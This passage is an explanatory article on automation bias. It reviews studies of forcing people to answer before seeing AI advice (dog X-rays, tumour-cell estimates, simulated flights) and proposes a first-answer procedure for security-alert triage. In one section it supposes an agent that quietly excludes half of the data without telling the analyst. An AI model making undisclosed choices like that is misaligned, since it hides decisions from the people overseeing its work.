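Forcing reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48%, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. If that difference is real, rejecting good advice cancelled most of the gain from rejecting bad advice.

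The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. The experiment therefore supports making people think before they accept advice, but it doesn't show that answering first works better than a half-minute wait.

Users rated the forcing designs lower, though only the difference in ratings of complexity was statistically significant. People who trusted the AI more or liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong.

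Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing helped most among people who enjoy mental effort, though this depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised success at finding the right ingredient from 8% to 29% among those who enjoy effort and from 9% to 26% among the rest. Only those who enjoy effort clearly improved at the harder task of also choosing the best substitute.

### Veterinary radiologists who answered first

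*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested how the timing of AI advice affects experts' judgements. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at the pet-care company Mars examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings each X-ray showed. Eleven saw the AI's results alongside the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's results, and could then revise their answers. The researchers judged accuracy against the majority view of a panel of radiologists.

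| | Saw the AI's results at once | Answered first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Findings flagged by the AI that they also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right, on less disputed findings | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, on less disputed findings | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which they found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

Answering first made the radiologists a little less likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong, though with so few radiologists some of these differences could be chance. Overall accuracy was 91% for those who saw the AI's results at once and 90% for those who answered first, compared with 94% for the AI alone.

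The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's. Judging by the published accuracy rates, the AI was right in roughly two-thirds of those conflicts. Answering first therefore protected the radiologists from some bad advice, but also led them to reject much correct advice.

When the AI flagged a finding that needed urgent care, radiologists reported it almost as often if they had answered before seeing the flag (65%) as if they saw the flag at once (67%). For less serious findings, the figures were 65% and 76%. The researchers made this comparison only after seeing their main results, but it suggests that experts may already look carefully for themselves when the stakes are high.

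### Pathologists with and without an AI's estimate

Before some genetic tests, a pathologist estimates what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are cancerous, because the test can miss a mutation if there are too few cancerous cells. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to make this estimate for 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with help from an AI that counts cells. The AI was a working system that was very accurate on about half the images and often far off on the others.

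With the AI, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had unlimited time, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had ten seconds per image.

The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for direct DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, the expert had crossed that threshold to agree with the AI. These changes corrected 29 wrong judgements but made 38 correct ones wrong. Advice can therefore make estimates more accurate on average and still make some decisions worse. If the true share is 40%, an expert who moves from 60% to 45% reduces the error without changing the decision, whereas a move from 27% to 23% changes the decision.

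Rosbach and colleagues calculate their rate of automation bias by dividing the 38 overturned judgements by all 560 estimates, which gives 7%. The overturned share is higher because the 38 are divided only by the number of cases in which the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong. If those cases made up a quarter of all estimates, the overturned share would be about 27%.

38 ÷ (560 ÷ 4) ≈ 27%

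However, some of the 38 would probably have changed without advice, because people seldom give exactly the same estimate twice. A group that repeated the task without the AI would have shown how many.

Time pressure did not make these reversals more common. There were 19 with the ten-second limit and 19 without it. But the errors in them were larger, averaging 27.8 points with the limit and 19.4 without. The experts also gave the AI more weight when they were short of time. Researchers often measure the weight of advice like this:

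weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

An expert who first says 40%, sees the AI's 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a variant of this measure that always falls between 0 and 1, and it averaged 0.48 without the time limit and 0.54 with it. Averaging two independent and equally good estimates is sensible, so a weight near 0.5 is not in itself a sign of bias. More worryingly, the experts also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, though less than when it was better.

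More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Across four bands of experience, from under five years to over 15, the weight they gave its advice fell by about 0.06 from each band to the next. Experts also relied on it slightly less if they had been more confident when working alone, and more if they were more confident when using it. The experienced experts' lower reliance isn't necessarily better, because they may have made less use of good advice.

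This design measures how advice changes answers, but it can't show whether answering first reduces automation bias. All the experts worked alone first, so no group saw the AI's estimate from the start. The researchers also left two weeks between the rounds to limit what people learned from the first. By then, most experts had probably forgotten their original estimates and couldn't compare the advice with them.

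### Making people answer for their accuracy

People may also look for evidence themselves if they expect to have to explain their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in 2000 with simulated flights. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) reports that participants who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer omission and commission errors and performed better overall. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) says that accountability helped when it applied to overall performance or decision accuracy.

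Omission errors fell in this experiment, though neither a second crew member nor a lesson about automation bias had reduced them in Skitka's other experiment. Someone who expects to be asked about missed events has a reason to watch the gauges even when the aid gives no alert.

A later experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, gave 52 students an aid for telling friends from enemies in simulated combat. Students made more errors when the aid was right 60% of the time than when it was right 80%, unless they were held accountable for their performance.

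Telling professionals that they are accountable may add little. Mosier and colleagues found that telling pilots this made no significant difference to their performance in an airline-style cockpit, although pilots who felt accountable regardless of what they were told double-checked the automation more. Most pilots may already have felt accountable for their aircraft, or careful pilots may both feel more accountable and check more.

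Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published experiments on accountability and automation, and notes that nobody knows how long the effect lasts. Wilkins also describes a review of research on accountability between people, which found that accountability usually helped most when people learned of it before deciding and did not know who would judge them. Hall (2015), in a review of workplace research, notes that accountability can strengthen biases as well as weaken them. One reason may be that an analyst whose manager admires the model can find it easiest to defend a decision that agrees with it.

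### Where a first answer can fail

The radiologists who answered first took no longer on average. Both groups spent just over three minutes per image. But individual averages ranged from about one minute to more than six, so the study could have missed a real difference. The radiologists also had to examine every X-ray whether or not they answered first, whereas a security analyst who would otherwise read only the model's summary needs extra time for a first answer. At three minutes each, first answers to 40 alerts would take two hours of her shift.

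An analyst may also enter any answer just to continue. In the X-ray study, radiologists had to estimate how likely each finding was, and about three-quarters of their estimates stayed at the default of 0%. Many of those were probably genuine, since most findings were absent, but nobody could tell which. An analyst who clicks "harmless" every time will be right about nearly all alerts. When the model later flags an attack, the record will make it look as if the model corrected her judgement, even though she never made one.

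Extra work can even increase over-reliance if it falls only on people who disagree with the AI. In *Bias in the Loop*, people who had to type a corrected value after rejecting an AI's suggestion accepted more wrong suggestions. This is a problem for Fogliato and colleagues' idea of making radiologists write down their reasons when they disagree with a confident AI about a critical finding, because radiologists could avoid the writing by agreeing. Asking for a short reason in every case would remove the incentive to agree.

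People may also defend a first answer because it is theirs, as the radiologists seem to have done. But when the agent in Anthropic's trial disagreed with views the data analysts had already stated, the analysts gave up 60% of them, and the dermatology physicians in Chanda's study abandoned 17 of 48 correct first answers. The analysts' opinions may have been easier to change because they were working in an unfamiliar field with an agent that argued its case, whereas the radiologists were working in their own specialty and saw only the AI's scores.

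### When the agent finishes first

An agent can search several systems and draft a report before an analyst has opened the ticket. If she had to repeat the investigation before reading the report, the agent would save her no time. She can instead write down a brief judgement first, such as the explanation she expects and the evidence that would change her mind. Similarly, a developer can write a test before reading an agent's code, and a data analyst can decide whether to give each farm equal weight before asking for an estimate.

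This works only for choices she knows about. If the agent excludes half the farms without telling her, she will not have recorded a view on that. The agent would have to stop at each such decision and ask for her view before giving its own. She also needs to see some of the evidence before giving her view. Otherwise the step could become what Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* calls "procedural theater", a human review too superficial to work as a safeguard.

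### A procedure for one alert

A security centre can choose which alerts need a first answer by comparing the time it takes with the harm it is likely to prevent. A first answer is worth asking for when

chance of a wrong all-clear × share of those errors it prevents × cost of a missed attack > time it takes

Suppose the model wrongly clears one alert in 50. Suppose also that giving an answer before seeing the model's advice takes an expert three minutes and prevents one in six of the resulting errors, which is close to the 16-point drop in over-reliance that Buçinca and colleagues found.

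| Alert | Cost of missing an attack | Expected saving from a first answer | Ask for one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login to an empty test machine | 5 hours | 300 ÷ 50 ÷ 6 = 1 minute | No |
| Login to the backup account | 100 hours | 6,000 ÷ 50 ÷ 6 = 20 minutes | Yes |

With these numbers, asking for a first answer is worthwhile when a missed attack would result in a loss of more than 15 hours. The rule doesn't account for the harm done when an analyst sticks to a wrong first answer, so the procedure must give the analyst a way to settle disagreements.

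When the backup account's alert arrives, the software shows the analyst the login and the size of the transfer but hides the model's verdict. She fills in a form with no default answer, giving her own verdict and the one fact that would do most to change it. She writes, "Suspicious, unless the transfer carries the number of a scheduled backup job."

The software then shows the model's verdict of "harmless", which is based on the start of a backup job and the login but doesn't include the fact she asked for. She opens the line that records the transfer, finds no job number and escalates the alert. The number of a scheduled job would have given her a good reason to accept the model's verdict over her own.

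| Her first answer | Model's verdict | What she does next |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmless | Closes the alert |
| Harmless | Attack | Checks the evidence that the model cites |
| Suspicious | Harmless | Checks the fact that she named |
| Suspicious | Attack | Escalates the alert |

If the check doesn't settle a disagreement, the software sends the alert to a colleague without showing either answer. It should do this automatically, because people who have answered first may be less inclined to ask for help. In the X-ray study, when radiologists reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a second opinion in 22% of cases if they had seen the AI's results from the start, but in 9% if they had answered first.

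The first analyst should remain responsible for the decision, since Cummings warns that people feel less responsible when they share a task. The centre should tell her in advance that reviewers will check a sample of her alerts, including ones where she and the model agreed, and may ask for her reasons. The reviewers should work without seeing the model's verdict or hers. The centre can then use their conclusions to count the wrong first answers that the model corrected and the right ones that it overturned.

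Those counts still can't show whether the first-answer step prevents errors. To find out, the centre could have the software randomly choose which alerts get the step, at least among those where missing an attack would mean losing around 15 hours and it is a close call whether to use the step. Real attacks are too rare to give a quick result, so the centre would need to mix in test alerts with known answers. If analysts make as many errors with the step as without it, the centre can stop asking for first answers on those alerts.
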